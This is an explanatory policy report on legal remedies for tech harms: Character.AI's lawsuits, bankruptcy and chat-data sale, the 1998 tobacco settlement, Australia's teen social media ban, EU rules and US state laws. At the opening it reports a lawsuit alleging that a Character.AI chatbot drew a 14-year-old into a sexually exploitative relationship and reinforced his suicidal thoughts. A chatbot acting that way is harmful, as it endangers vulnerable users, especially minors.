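Character.AI's app lets people create AI characters and talk to them. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that the industry had deliberately designed chatbots to hook children, with humanlike mannerisms and constant validation. Other families brought similar suits.

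The families also sued Google, which could pay. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Much of that money reportedly went to the start-up's shareholders. A company can thus pay out most of its value before the people it may have harmed get to court, leaving a richer co-defendant as their best hope of compensation.

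On January 7, 2026, court documents showed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle suits over harm to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Neither the amounts nor the split between the two companies is public, so it is impossible to say whether Character.AI paid enough to hurt it or Google covered most of the cost. Any conduct terms are also unknown, so other parents cannot tell whether Character.AI promised the families anything about its product.

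Character.AI made its largest known product change before the settlements. In late 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company called its measures more conservative than its peers'. The lawsuits probably contributed, and pressure from Congress and state officials may have too. As with Facebook's face recognition, the threat of further payments may have mattered more than any payment already made.

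The families' settlements did not protect Character.AI from state lawsuits. Kentucky sued the next day, in the first case by a state over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued in May over the unlicensed practice of medicine.

### How far the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company keeps operating while a court supervises how it handles its debts. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court filing the next day, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company first cited its high costs, "coupled with potential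 litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The Bot Mutiny article also relays figures that 404 Media found in a declaration by Adams.

Based on those figures, legal costs can explain at most about half of Character.AI's monthly loss by August 2026. From January to August, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even at peak revenue and with no legal costs, it would have lost over $4 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal costs could account for about half of that only if revenue was at its peak and the company had no other expenses.

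The lawsuits may also have done indirect damage that the monthly figures do not isolate. The company presumably lost users when it shut minors out of open-ended chat, and investors may have hesitated to put in money while its liabilities had no clear limit. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Character.AI told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. A company explaining its own failure has little reason to play down its legal costs, so this admission is fairly strong evidence that the lawsuits hastened the bankruptcy but were not its main cause.

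### The sale of the chats

Character.AI's most valuable assets included its users' chat histories. The planned sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Each chat was linked to the user's profile, and some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

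In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any sale. Character.AI's draft contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In November the company proposed an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created the day before. It tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The bid placed no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

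By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the AI models trained on it. Jones explains that they included the models because deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has learned from them, and people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. In an earlier case, from 2022, the Federal Trade Commission made the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss program for children, destroy algorithms built with data from users under 13.

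Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid of just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The timing suggests that the attorneys general helped bring about this exclusion. However, the buyer will get the AI models, and may also get the chats of children who gave a false age. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

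### Where unpaid claimants stand

The winning bid for Character.AI's app and ongoing business includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims, bringing the total cash to $44.7 million. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The proceeds would not cover those debts in full, even before the costs of the bankruptcy.

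If the company kept losing money at August's rate, it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and the planned closing at the end of December. Lenders with collateral, the bankruptcy's lawyers and the costs of running the business during the case are generally paid before ordinary damages claims. In a liquidation, US law gives even lower priority to penalties that don't compensate anyone, so fines meant to deter are among the last debts paid.

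Families with unresolved suits, or still owed settlement money by Character.AI, would therefore probably get only part of any money due to them. Google's share of the January settlements does not depend on the bankruptcy. Kentucky and Pennsylvania can generally still seek orders about the company's conduct, since bankruptcy does not stop a state from enforcing its laws, but they can collect money only through the bankruptcy process.

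Character.AI is asking the court to let it sell its assets free and clear of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the app will keep its characters and adult users but shed most of its liabilities, and claimants will generally be unable to pursue the buyer instead. The sale also puts claimants in an uncomfortable position, because the more a bidder pays for users' chats, the more money there is for the families and states that Character.AI owes. Clearview's victims similarly benefit when it sells more searches.

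### What insurance or a bond would change

A legislature could require companies to show that they can pay before they launch a risky product. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares two such requirements, owning a minimum amount of assets and buying liability insurance. Few judgment-proof companies would buy full coverage voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for harm that they could otherwise leave to their victims.

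The effect of insurance depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is. The table uses the earlier example of a company that can halve a 10% risk of a harm of 100 by spending 3. The premium is assumed to equal the average payout the insurer expects.

| Firm's situation | Average cost without the precaution | Average cost with it | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets above 100, no insurance | 10 | 8 | Yes |
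| Assets of 10, no insurance | 1 | 3.5 | No |
| Full insurance, lower premium for careful firms | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Full insurance, same premium for all | 10 | 13 | No |

If the insurer charges careful and careless firms the same, full insurance removes even the small incentive to be careful the firm had when its own 10 was at stake. The victims get paid, though, and a business that earns only 6 can no longer afford to operate.

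An insurer could have tested Character.AI's chatbots by posing as a 14-year-old and charged the company less if it kept minors out, which might have brought that change forward by years. But the insurer would have had no past claims to help it estimate the risk of a death, so the premium would have been largely a guess. For Clearview, the risky conduct was the entire business. An insurer that had to cover $1,000 for every face from Illinois would probably have refused or charged more than Clearview could earn, so the insurance requirement would have worked as a ban. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the harm is as large as the statutory damages imply.

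A bond, meaning money set aside in advance for possible victims, avoids some of these difficulties. Clearview's lenders could not have claimed it first, and the class could have had cash instead of a stake in the company's growth. But a bond ties up money that a start-up needs. A $50 million bond would have taken a third of the $150 million that Character.AI raised in 2023, while Google or Meta could easily post the same amount. Shavell recognizes this drawback of minimum asset requirements, which can keep out a poor but careful company whose product is worth its risks.

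Lawmakers could instead let injured people collect before secured lenders do. Companies would not have to set money aside, but lenders would have a reason to look into a company's risks before lending, and they would charge dangerous companies more interest. This would have helped the Clearview class, which ranked behind the noteholders. It would do less at a company financed mainly by shareholders, because they already rank last and can lose no more than they invested.

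## The 1998 tobacco settlement and the law that followed

State attorneys general call Meta's deal the largest state consumer-protection settlement outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s (Hong, 2026, *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement*). The main tobacco agreement dates from November 1998, so researchers have had time to measure its effects. Congress has since passed a law on the tobacco industry.

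The states had sued to recover what they spent on treating sick smokers, largely through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Smoking-related health care cost more than $50 billion in 1993, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately. The other 46 states then reached a joint agreement with the four largest cigarette companies: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard.

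### What the companies agreed to

Under the *Master Settlement Agreement*, the companies pay the states every year, with no end date. The base annual payment rises from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018. The payments were expected to total about $206 billion over the first 25 years. Each payment goes up with inflation, by at least 3% a year, and goes down when the companies sell fewer cigarettes.

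The sales adjustment mattered more. Without it, the $9 billion payment, less about 11% for the four states that settled separately and increased by 3% a year from 2000, would have reached at least $16.8 billion by 2025. The states received $6.3 billion that year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. Falling sales explain most of the gap, and payment disputes explain some of the rest. From 1998 to 2025, the 46 states and the other jurisdictions that signed received $171.2 billion. Truth Initiative's *The Master Settlement Agreement* puts the health-care cost of smoking at $75.5 billion a year in the late 1990s, so 27 years of payments would cover a little over two years of that cost.

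The conduct terms mostly concerned marketing. The companies had to remove their billboards and advertisements on buses and trains within 150 days. They had to stop using cartoons, selling branded clothing and paying to have cigarettes appear in films. They could sponsor only one event a year under a brand name. They promised not to oppose certain state bills against youth smoking. They also had to dissolve the industry's lobbying institute and open internal documents to the public. They could still advertise in magazines and shops, and offer discounts.

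The settlement's billboard ban went further than a state could have gone alone. In 1999 Massachusetts adopted its own rules to close gaps in the settlement, including a ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts ban in 2001. It ruled that federal law preempted the ban for cigarettes and that the ban violated the First Amendment for other tobacco products. The companies' promise to remove all their billboards remained in force.

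In return, the companies got a broader release than Meta or Anthropic did. The states gave up their claims over past conduct and any future claim for money over the ordinary use of cigarettes, including future health-care costs. A company can keep selling the product that caused the harm as long as it makes its annual payment, which comes close to what Cooter calls a price. The states can still go to court to stop unlawful conduct, and individual smokers can still sue.

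The release also covers cities and counties, and its limits are still in dispute. In some circumstances, a company that pays a city over a released claim can deduct the sum from the state's share. The companies wanted to do this in Maryland if they lost Baltimore's environmental lawsuit. In November 2026 a court ruled that they could not, according to *Attorney General Brown Secures First-in-the-Nation Ruling Protecting Maryland’s Tobacco Settlement Funds*, from the Office of the Attorney General of Maryland.

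### Companies that did not sign

A cigarette company that stayed out of the settlement owed nothing under it, so it could undercut the signers' prices. The signers therefore negotiated a reduction in their payments if they lost market share. The reduction applies when their combined share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level and economic consultants find that the settlement contributed significantly to the loss. Up to a limit, each point lost beyond the first two reduces the payments by 3%. If the signers' share fell by eight points, six would count and the payments would drop by 18%.

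A state can avoid the reduction by passing and diligently enforcing a model statute attached to the agreement. The statute requires companies that haven't joined the agreement to pay a fixed sum per cigarette into escrow, where an outside party holds the money in case the state later wins a claim against them. These payments remove most of the companies' price advantage.

The states had a strong reason to pass the statute, because any payment reduction that one state avoided was added to the reductions of the others. If states entitled to half the money were exempt in the example above, the rest would lose 36% of their payments instead of 18%. If only one state lacked the statute, it could lose its entire payment. All 46 states passed it. Their legislatures voted on a text that the companies and the attorneys general had already agreed on, and a state that changed the wording risked losing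 its protection.

Most of the industry joined the settlement. It eventually included more than 45 companies, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General. A company that joined late had to pay what it would have owed since 1998. General Tobacco, a discount manufacturer that joined nearly six years late, stopped production in 2010, partly because it could not meet these back payments.

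It also led to years of litigation over money. Several companies withheld about $800 million in 2006. Arbitrators took until 2013 to rule that nine states had properly enforced their escrow statutes in 2003 and six had not. Washington state later recovered about $66 million from Philip Morris and more than $277 million from other companies, according to The Seattle Medium's *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris In Tobacco Settlement*. Still, the tobacco states could bind companies outside the settlement because their legislatures passed laws. Meta's clause on its rivals offers the attorneys general money but gives them no new power over TikTok or YouTube.

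### Cigarette prices and youth smoking

When the largest tobacco companies signed the settlement, they raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack, which increased the retail price by about 21%. They thus passed much of the cost on to smokers. Cigarette consumption fell by about 6.5% in 1999, mostly because of the higher prices, according to *Tobacco Settlement* (Shames, 2007), Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

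Youth smoking fell much more steeply. In the federal government's survey of high-school students, the share who had smoked in the past month rose from 27.5% in 1991 to 36.4% in 1997, then fell to 21.9% in 2003 and 3.8% in 2021. It is hard to say how much of this decline the settlement caused, because there are no unaffected states for comparison. The settlement took effect in 46 states at once, and the other four had settlements of their own. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth from 1991 to 2022* points out that the agreement also coincided with other policies against smoking.

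Studies of individual causes give a partial answer. The review *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* found five studies of whether higher prices or taxes stop young people from starting to smoke. Four found a clear effect, with a 10% price increase reducing the number who start by 0.9% to 6.5%. At those rates, the settlement's 21% price increase would have cut the number of new young smokers by 2% to 14%.

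The higher price may have reduced smoking less than such estimates suggest. Earlier research implied that it would reduce smoking during pregnancy by 7% to 21%. Levy and Meara (2006) examined records of mothers' smoking for ten million US births between 1996 and early 2000, and found a much smaller decline after allowing for the existing downward trend. Pregnant women are not typical of teenagers, but the study measured the effect of this price increase instead of inferring it from other increases.

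The settlement also paid for a national foundation, now called Truth Initiative, which ran television advertisements aimed at teenagers. The campaign reached some parts of the country more than others, so Farrelly and colleagues (2005) could compare students who had more and less exposure to it. Youth smoking fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22% of that decline, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. Some of the researchers worked for the foundation, but their comparison is still better evidence for an effect of the settlement than the overall decline is, because cigarette prices rose nationwide while the amount of advertising varied from place to place.

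Other laws were changing at the same time. A 1992 federal law pressed states to stop shops from selling cigarettes to minors, and the share of inspected shops that broke the rule fell from about 40% in 1997 to 11% in 2006. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking among adolescents* estimated that a 25-point improvement in compliance discouraged youth smoking about as much as a $2 price increase. Adjusted for inflation, $2 is more than three times the price increase that followed the settlement. States also raised cigarette taxes repeatedly. The settlement probably contributed to the fall in youth smoking, through prices and advertising, but most of the fall cannot be credited to it.

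### How the states spent the money

The agreement did not restrict how states could use their payments. By 2005 they had received $52.6 billion, including about $16 billion that 15 states had borrowed from investors against their future payments. Shames reported how the states used this money and the interest they earned on it.

| Use, 2000–2005 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $16.8 billion | 30.0% |
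| Budget shortfalls | $12.8 billion | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | $3.4 billion | 6.0% |
| Education | $3.1 billion | 5.5% |
| Tobacco growers and tobacco-growing regions | $2.0 billion | 3.6% |
| Tobacco control | $1.9 billion | 3.5% |

States therefore spent slightly more on helping tobacco growers and their regions than on reducing tobacco use. Health care received the largest share, which fits the states' original suits over medical costs. But spending on prevention could have had the greatest effect on smoking. *Patterns in first and daily cigarette initiation among youth and young adults* cites research showing that higher state spending on tobacco control from 2002 to 2008 contributed to a significant fall in the number of young people who started smoking.

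States spent $749.7 million on tobacco prevention in fiscal 2002, $456.7 million in 2012 and $728.6 million in 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*. After inflation, the 2026 figure is far below the 2002 figure. It is 22% of what the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends, and only Maine meets the recommendation, according to the group's *Broken Promises to Our Children*. Prevention spending equals about 10% of the settlement money, or 3.4% of settlement money and tobacco taxes combined, which is the figure the group often cites.

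The settlement still changed state spending on prevention, since only Arizona, California and Massachusetts had spent anything on it before 1999. It has also outlasted some federal efforts. The CDC's Office on Smoking and Health has been "effectively dismantled", according to the American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control 2026* (2026), but the tobacco companies must still pay the states.

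But the payments also gave the states a stake in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that posting the bond might cause it to miss its next settlement payment. More than 30 attorneys general, whose states were owed that money, supported a smaller bond.

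### Why the federal law took until 2009

In 1996, two years before the settlement, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority to regulate cigarettes on the grounds that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The tobacco companies challenged this in court.

In June 1997, while that case was pending, the companies and a group of attorneys general proposed a larger deal. The industry would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation in exchange for protection from class actions and punitive damages. Only Congress could grant that protection. The Senate's bill raised the cost to $516 billion and removed much of the protection, so the companies campaigned against it. In June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate on the bill, three fewer than it needed. Five months later, the states signed an agreement that required payments and kept many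 of the proposed marketing limits but left out FDA regulation.

The Supreme Court ruled against the FDA in March 2000, by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the agency would have to ban cigarettes if it had authority over them, because it could not find them safe. Yet Congress had passed several laws, including one on warning labels, that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. The FDA therefore needed a new statute before it could regulate cigarettes.

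Congress passed one in June 2009, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. It covers much that the settlement had left alone.

| Subject | 1998 settlement | 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that signed | All manufacturers and sellers |
| Billboards | Banned | No general ban |
| Brand-name sponsorship | One event a year | Banned |
| Flavored cigarettes | No rule | Banned, except menthol |
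| "Light" and "mild" labels | No rule | Banned without FDA permission |
| Nicotine | No rule | FDA can limit it, but not require zero |
| New products | No rule | FDA must authorize them |

The settlement arguably delayed this law. In 1997 the companies were willing to accept FDA regulation to end the states' lawsuits. Once the states had settled for money and marketing limits, they could no longer offer to drop the lawsuits in exchange for regulation. The settlement also discouraged new federal charges on tobacco, because if Congress passed the money to the states, the companies could deduct it from their settlement payments.

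However, this deduction applied only to laws passed by November 2002, and a law that only gave the FDA authority would not have triggered it, because the deduction concerned money. Congress had also failed to act before the states signed, and for more than a year afterwards the FDA was defending the authority it had claimed. The later obstacles were mainly political. In 2004 the Senate approved FDA regulation, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final bill. The House passed a version in 2008, which the Bush administration opposed.

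The settlement also contributed to the law, partly through its failures. The companies' yearly spending on cigarette marketing rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, mainly because of price discounts, which the agreement allowed. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies were still marketing to young people, although the settlement prohibited them from targeting anyone under 18. In the text of the 2009 Act, Congress cited both the increased spending and the judge's finding as reasons for passing it. Shames presented the figures on state spending to a Senate committee considering FDA regulation in 2007.

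Philip Morris supported the law. Its smaller rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, complaining that limits on marketing would protect the market share of Marlboro, Philip Morris's leading brand. Meta's critics make a similar complaint about its terms for TikTok and YouTube. A statute does not remove that problem, but Reynolds and Lorillard could at least argue against the bill in Congress.

### The case against regulation through litigation

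The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in *Smoke-Filled Rooms* (2002) that the tobacco settlement was in effect a cigarette tax that no legislature had voted for. The payments depend on future cigarette sales rather than on harm already done, as ordinary damages do. A company that had never misled anyone would still have to pay if it joined. Smokers, whom the companies had allegedly deceived, bear most of the cost through higher prices, and they have lower incomes than average.

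Viscusi also questioned whether the states had lost money. Smokers need more medical care while alive, but they die earlier and so collect less in pensions and nursing-home care. He calculated that smokers already paid more in cigarette taxes than they cost the states. This is relevant to whether the states deserved compensation, but it is a poor argument against discouraging smoking, because it counts early deaths as savings.

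A related objection is that lawyers with a large financial stake in a settlement should not help design public policy. Many states hired private firms that would be paid only if the states recovered money. Arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion to the lawyers for Florida, Mississippi and Texas, three of the four states that settled separately. Critics also complain that the settlement protected the large companies from competition. Cigarette wholesalers sued over this, and in 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that they had described a plausible antitrust violation but dismissed the case because the companies had immunity for a deal they had negotiated with state governments.

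Defenders answer that legislatures had failed to act for decades after the dangers of smoking were known. In *When All Else Fails* (2007), the law professor Wendy Wagner adds that companies often know far more about their products than regulators do, and that lawsuits can force them to hand over the evidence. The tobacco cases made millions of pages of internal documents public.

The two sides disagree about how to interpret a legislature's inaction. Critics see a refusal to pass a tax as a democratic decision that attorneys general should respect. This argument is less convincing for tobacco in 1998, when a majority of senators wanted to proceed with a bill that would have cost the companies far more than the settlement. But that doesn't show that a majority supported the settlement, which gave the FDA no authority.

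State legislatures had some control after the settlement. Besides passing the escrow statutes, 30 of them enacted laws restricting how their state could use the money, and voters did the same in six states. None of them could renegotiate the payments or the release.

Viscusi's tax argument applies less to Meta. Its guaranteed payment is a fixed sum that does not rise with teenagers' use of its apps, and the company cannot easily pass the cost on to teenagers, who use the apps for free. The objection about who makes the rules applies more strongly, because limits on when teenagers may use an app affect the public more directly than a ban on cigarette billboards did.

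## How statutory rules compare

Legislatures have passed laws on many of the subjects the Meta and Anthropic settlements cover. Australia has barred children under 16 from having social media accounts, California regulates companion chatbots, and the European Union has set duties for companies that train large AI models. These laws apply to whole industries, but several are too new to have led to a penalty, and US courts have blocked others.

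### Shavell's four tests

A government can control a risky activity through liability, which lets people sue after they suffer harm, or through regulation, which sets rules in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four tests for choosing between them.

The first test is who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its product better than any regulator, that favors liability, because the company can choose the right precautions itself, provided it expects to pay for the harm. The next two tests are whether the company could pay and whether it might escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm takes years to appear. If there is serious doubt that the company could pay or would be sued, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, and regulation works better. The last test is what each system costs to run. Courts deal mainly with cases in which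 someone claims harm, whereas a regulator has to check everyone.

Suppose a precaution costs 50 and removes all the harm a platform causes. One platform causes harm of 100 and another causes 40, but the regulator can't tell them apart. A rule requiring both to take the precaution prevents harm of 140 at a cost of 100, a net gain of 40. It would be better if only the more harmful platform took it, for a net gain of 50. Liability achieves this if both platforms always pay for their harm, because the less harmful one would rather pay 40 than spend 50. But if the more harmful platform has less than a 50% chance of paying, it skips the precaution too, and the gain is zero.

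A government can also combine regulation with liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both generally works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a moderate minimum standard for everyone, and the prospect of lawsuits gives the most dangerous companies a reason to do more.

The tests conflict for teenagers on social media. Meta knew far more than any legislature about how its features affected its users. But a teenager's depression can have many causes, few families can afford to sue, and Section 230 blocks some claims, so a platform has a good chance of never paying. State attorneys general make payment more likely by suing on behalf of the public, though they took five years to get from an investigation of Instagram to a court order. The ability to pay matters most for chatbot start-ups. Character.AI's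 assets sold for less than its debts, which is a strong argument for rules that apply before harm occurs.

Liability works better for pirated books. The precaution, buying a copy, is easy to understand. Anthropic could pay, and a class action let authors claim for nearly half a million works at once. Lawyers' fees and other costs took about 8% of the fund, compared with the 39.1% that lawyers in the Clearview case receive. The weak point was detection, because outsiders could not see what Anthropic had downloaded.

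### Australia's minimum age

Australia's law took effect on December 10, 2025. It requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts, and children and parents face no penalty. The law already covers TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat as well as Meta. The US states hope to achieve the same reach through Meta's contingent payment.

The first results of Australia's ban are modest. The share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March, according to figures from the regulator, eSafety, reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used social media at all fell by only about a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Accounts declined most clearly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media*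 (2026).

The small drop in use does not prove that platforms broke the law, because children may still watch videos without an account. But most children who had accounts before the law still had one in March or had opened a new one, and eSafety blamed poor age checks. Meta says the law affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. That number is hard to compare with the survey because one child can open several accounts.

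By March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It can force companies to hand over information, as it did for its first compliance report, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), but only a court can fine them. "We do not have a fine-issuing button," the regulator told senators in its *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. In October, ten months after the law took effect, the responsible minister said the commissioner was preparing her case. Stanciuc (2026) named Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube as the targets in *Social media ban*.

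Australia's "reasonable steps" standard is harder for a regulator to enforce than the Meta settlement, which sets maximum error rates that a tester can measure. eSafety has to persuade a judge that a platform could reasonably have done more.

The maximum fine is A$54.6 million, or about US$38 million, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*. Meta made that much profit every five and a half hours in 2025. The government has proposed doubling the maximum for systematic breaches, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but the doubled fine would still equal less than half a day's profit. Evidence from the US trial suggests that small fines may not make Meta comply. A day before the settlement, the states showed a Meta design director a 2023 slide deck he had co-written about the company's response to regulation. One slide read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", as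 Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reported. He said he did not remember writing it, and a single slide does not establish company policy.

Reddit and a group called the Digital Freedom Project challenged the law on constitutional grounds in late 2025, arguing that it restricts political communication. Australia's highest court heard challenges to the law in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

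### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU regulates how platforms are designed but does not ban children from using them. Its Digital Services Act has applied since August 2023 to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and since February 2024 to the rest. Platforms open to minors must protect these users' privacy and safety, and may not show them advertisements based on profiling. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not depend on profiling, and must assess and reduce the risks their design creates.

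The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, close to the guaranteed payment in the US settlement. In practice the Commission has been much more restrained. It imposed its first fine, €120 million on X, in December 2025, two years after opening the case. The violations involved X's verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, and none specifically concerned children.

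In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommendation system. TikTok can contest this, and a preliminary view imposes no duty. Still, the Commission could challenge infinite scroll directly, whereas Section 230 kept the federal judge in Oakland from hearing the states' unfair-design claim about it.

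European enforcers also settle. In 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok offered to withdraw the rewards permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding 105 days after opening the case. The case moved quickly partly because the rewards were a new feature that TikTok's business did not depend on.

The Act gives outsiders more information than the Meta settlement. The largest platforms must publish their risk assessments and independent audit reports, though they may remove confidential passages. Qualified researchers can also request internal data. Meta's US auditor reports confidentially to the states, so researchers may learn more about Instagram's risks from European documents than from American ones.

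### US state laws and free speech

US legislatures face a stricter constitutional limit than the EU does. The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, and teenagers have both rights. Results for state laws vary widely.

| State law | Main rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | No personalized feed for minors unless a parent consents | Age-check rules start in January 2027 |
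| California SB 976 | Similar limits on feeds, and hidden like counts | Appeals court blocked only the like-count rule |
| Virginia SB 854 | One hour a day for under-16s | Blocked |
| Utah SB 194 | Age checks with 95% accuracy | Blocked |
| Florida HB 3 | No accounts under 14 | Appeals court allowed enforcement in November 2025 |

State attorneys general are the main enforcers. New York's can seek up to $5,000 per violation, Virginia's up to $7,500 and Florida's up to $50,000. Florida sued Snap under its law in April 2025. A judge later blocked the law, but the appeals court let enforcement resume while the case continued.

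In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let most of California's law stand for the time being but blocked its rule on like counts. The court said the rule "is not the least restrictive way" to protect minors' mental health, as quoted in Kosseff's *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal* (2026). A trade group had brought the case, and the court ruled that a challenge to the feed limits as they apply to a particular company requires that company to take part, so Meta filed its own suit two months later, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

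Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers less than a year after the court had blocked a law requiring something similar. The settlement also includes time limits. Legislators have generally avoided hard daily limits for constitutional reasons and because cutting a teenager off at night could be dangerous in a crisis, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The settlement partly addresses the safety concern by exempting messages.

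New York's age-check rules are stricter than the settlement for ages 13 to 15 and looser for ages 16 and 17. They let a method misclassify as adults up to 1% of 13-year-olds, 2% of those aged 14 and 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. With equal numbers at each age, the limits average about 1.7% for ages 13 to 15, compared with 3% for commercial methods under the settlement, and 11.5% for ages 16 and 17, compared with 10%.

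The settlement and New York's rules measure accuracy slightly differently. The settlement's figures leave out teenagers who trick the system, while New York has a separate rule requiring platforms to detect 98% of such attempts. New York also counts inconclusive checks in one of its two accuracy standards, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. New York signed the settlement too, so Meta will have to satisfy both. From January, teenage users in New York should get a non-personalized feed by default, while the settlement gives teenagers elsewhere only the option.

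Courts have not settled how broadly governments can require age checks. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argues that the Constitution would not allow a government to require them for all users of a general platform. The Texas ruling does not resolve her objection, because a social network carries mostly lawful speech that minors may see.

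### What Congress has done

Congress had come close to passing a law on children's online safety by early December 2026 but had not done so. The Senate approved an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. On June 29, 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. Bernard (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the package faced long odds in the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a new version of KOSA in August.

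KOSA and the House bill differ mainly over a "duty of care". KOSA would make platforms responsible for designing their services to prevent harms such as anxiety, depression and eating disorders. The House bill would instead require reasonable policies against narrower dangers, including violence, sexual abuse and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026). Technology companies and free-speech groups fear that a broad duty would lead platforms to delete lawful posts to avoid liability. The House drafters doubted that such a duty would survive in court.

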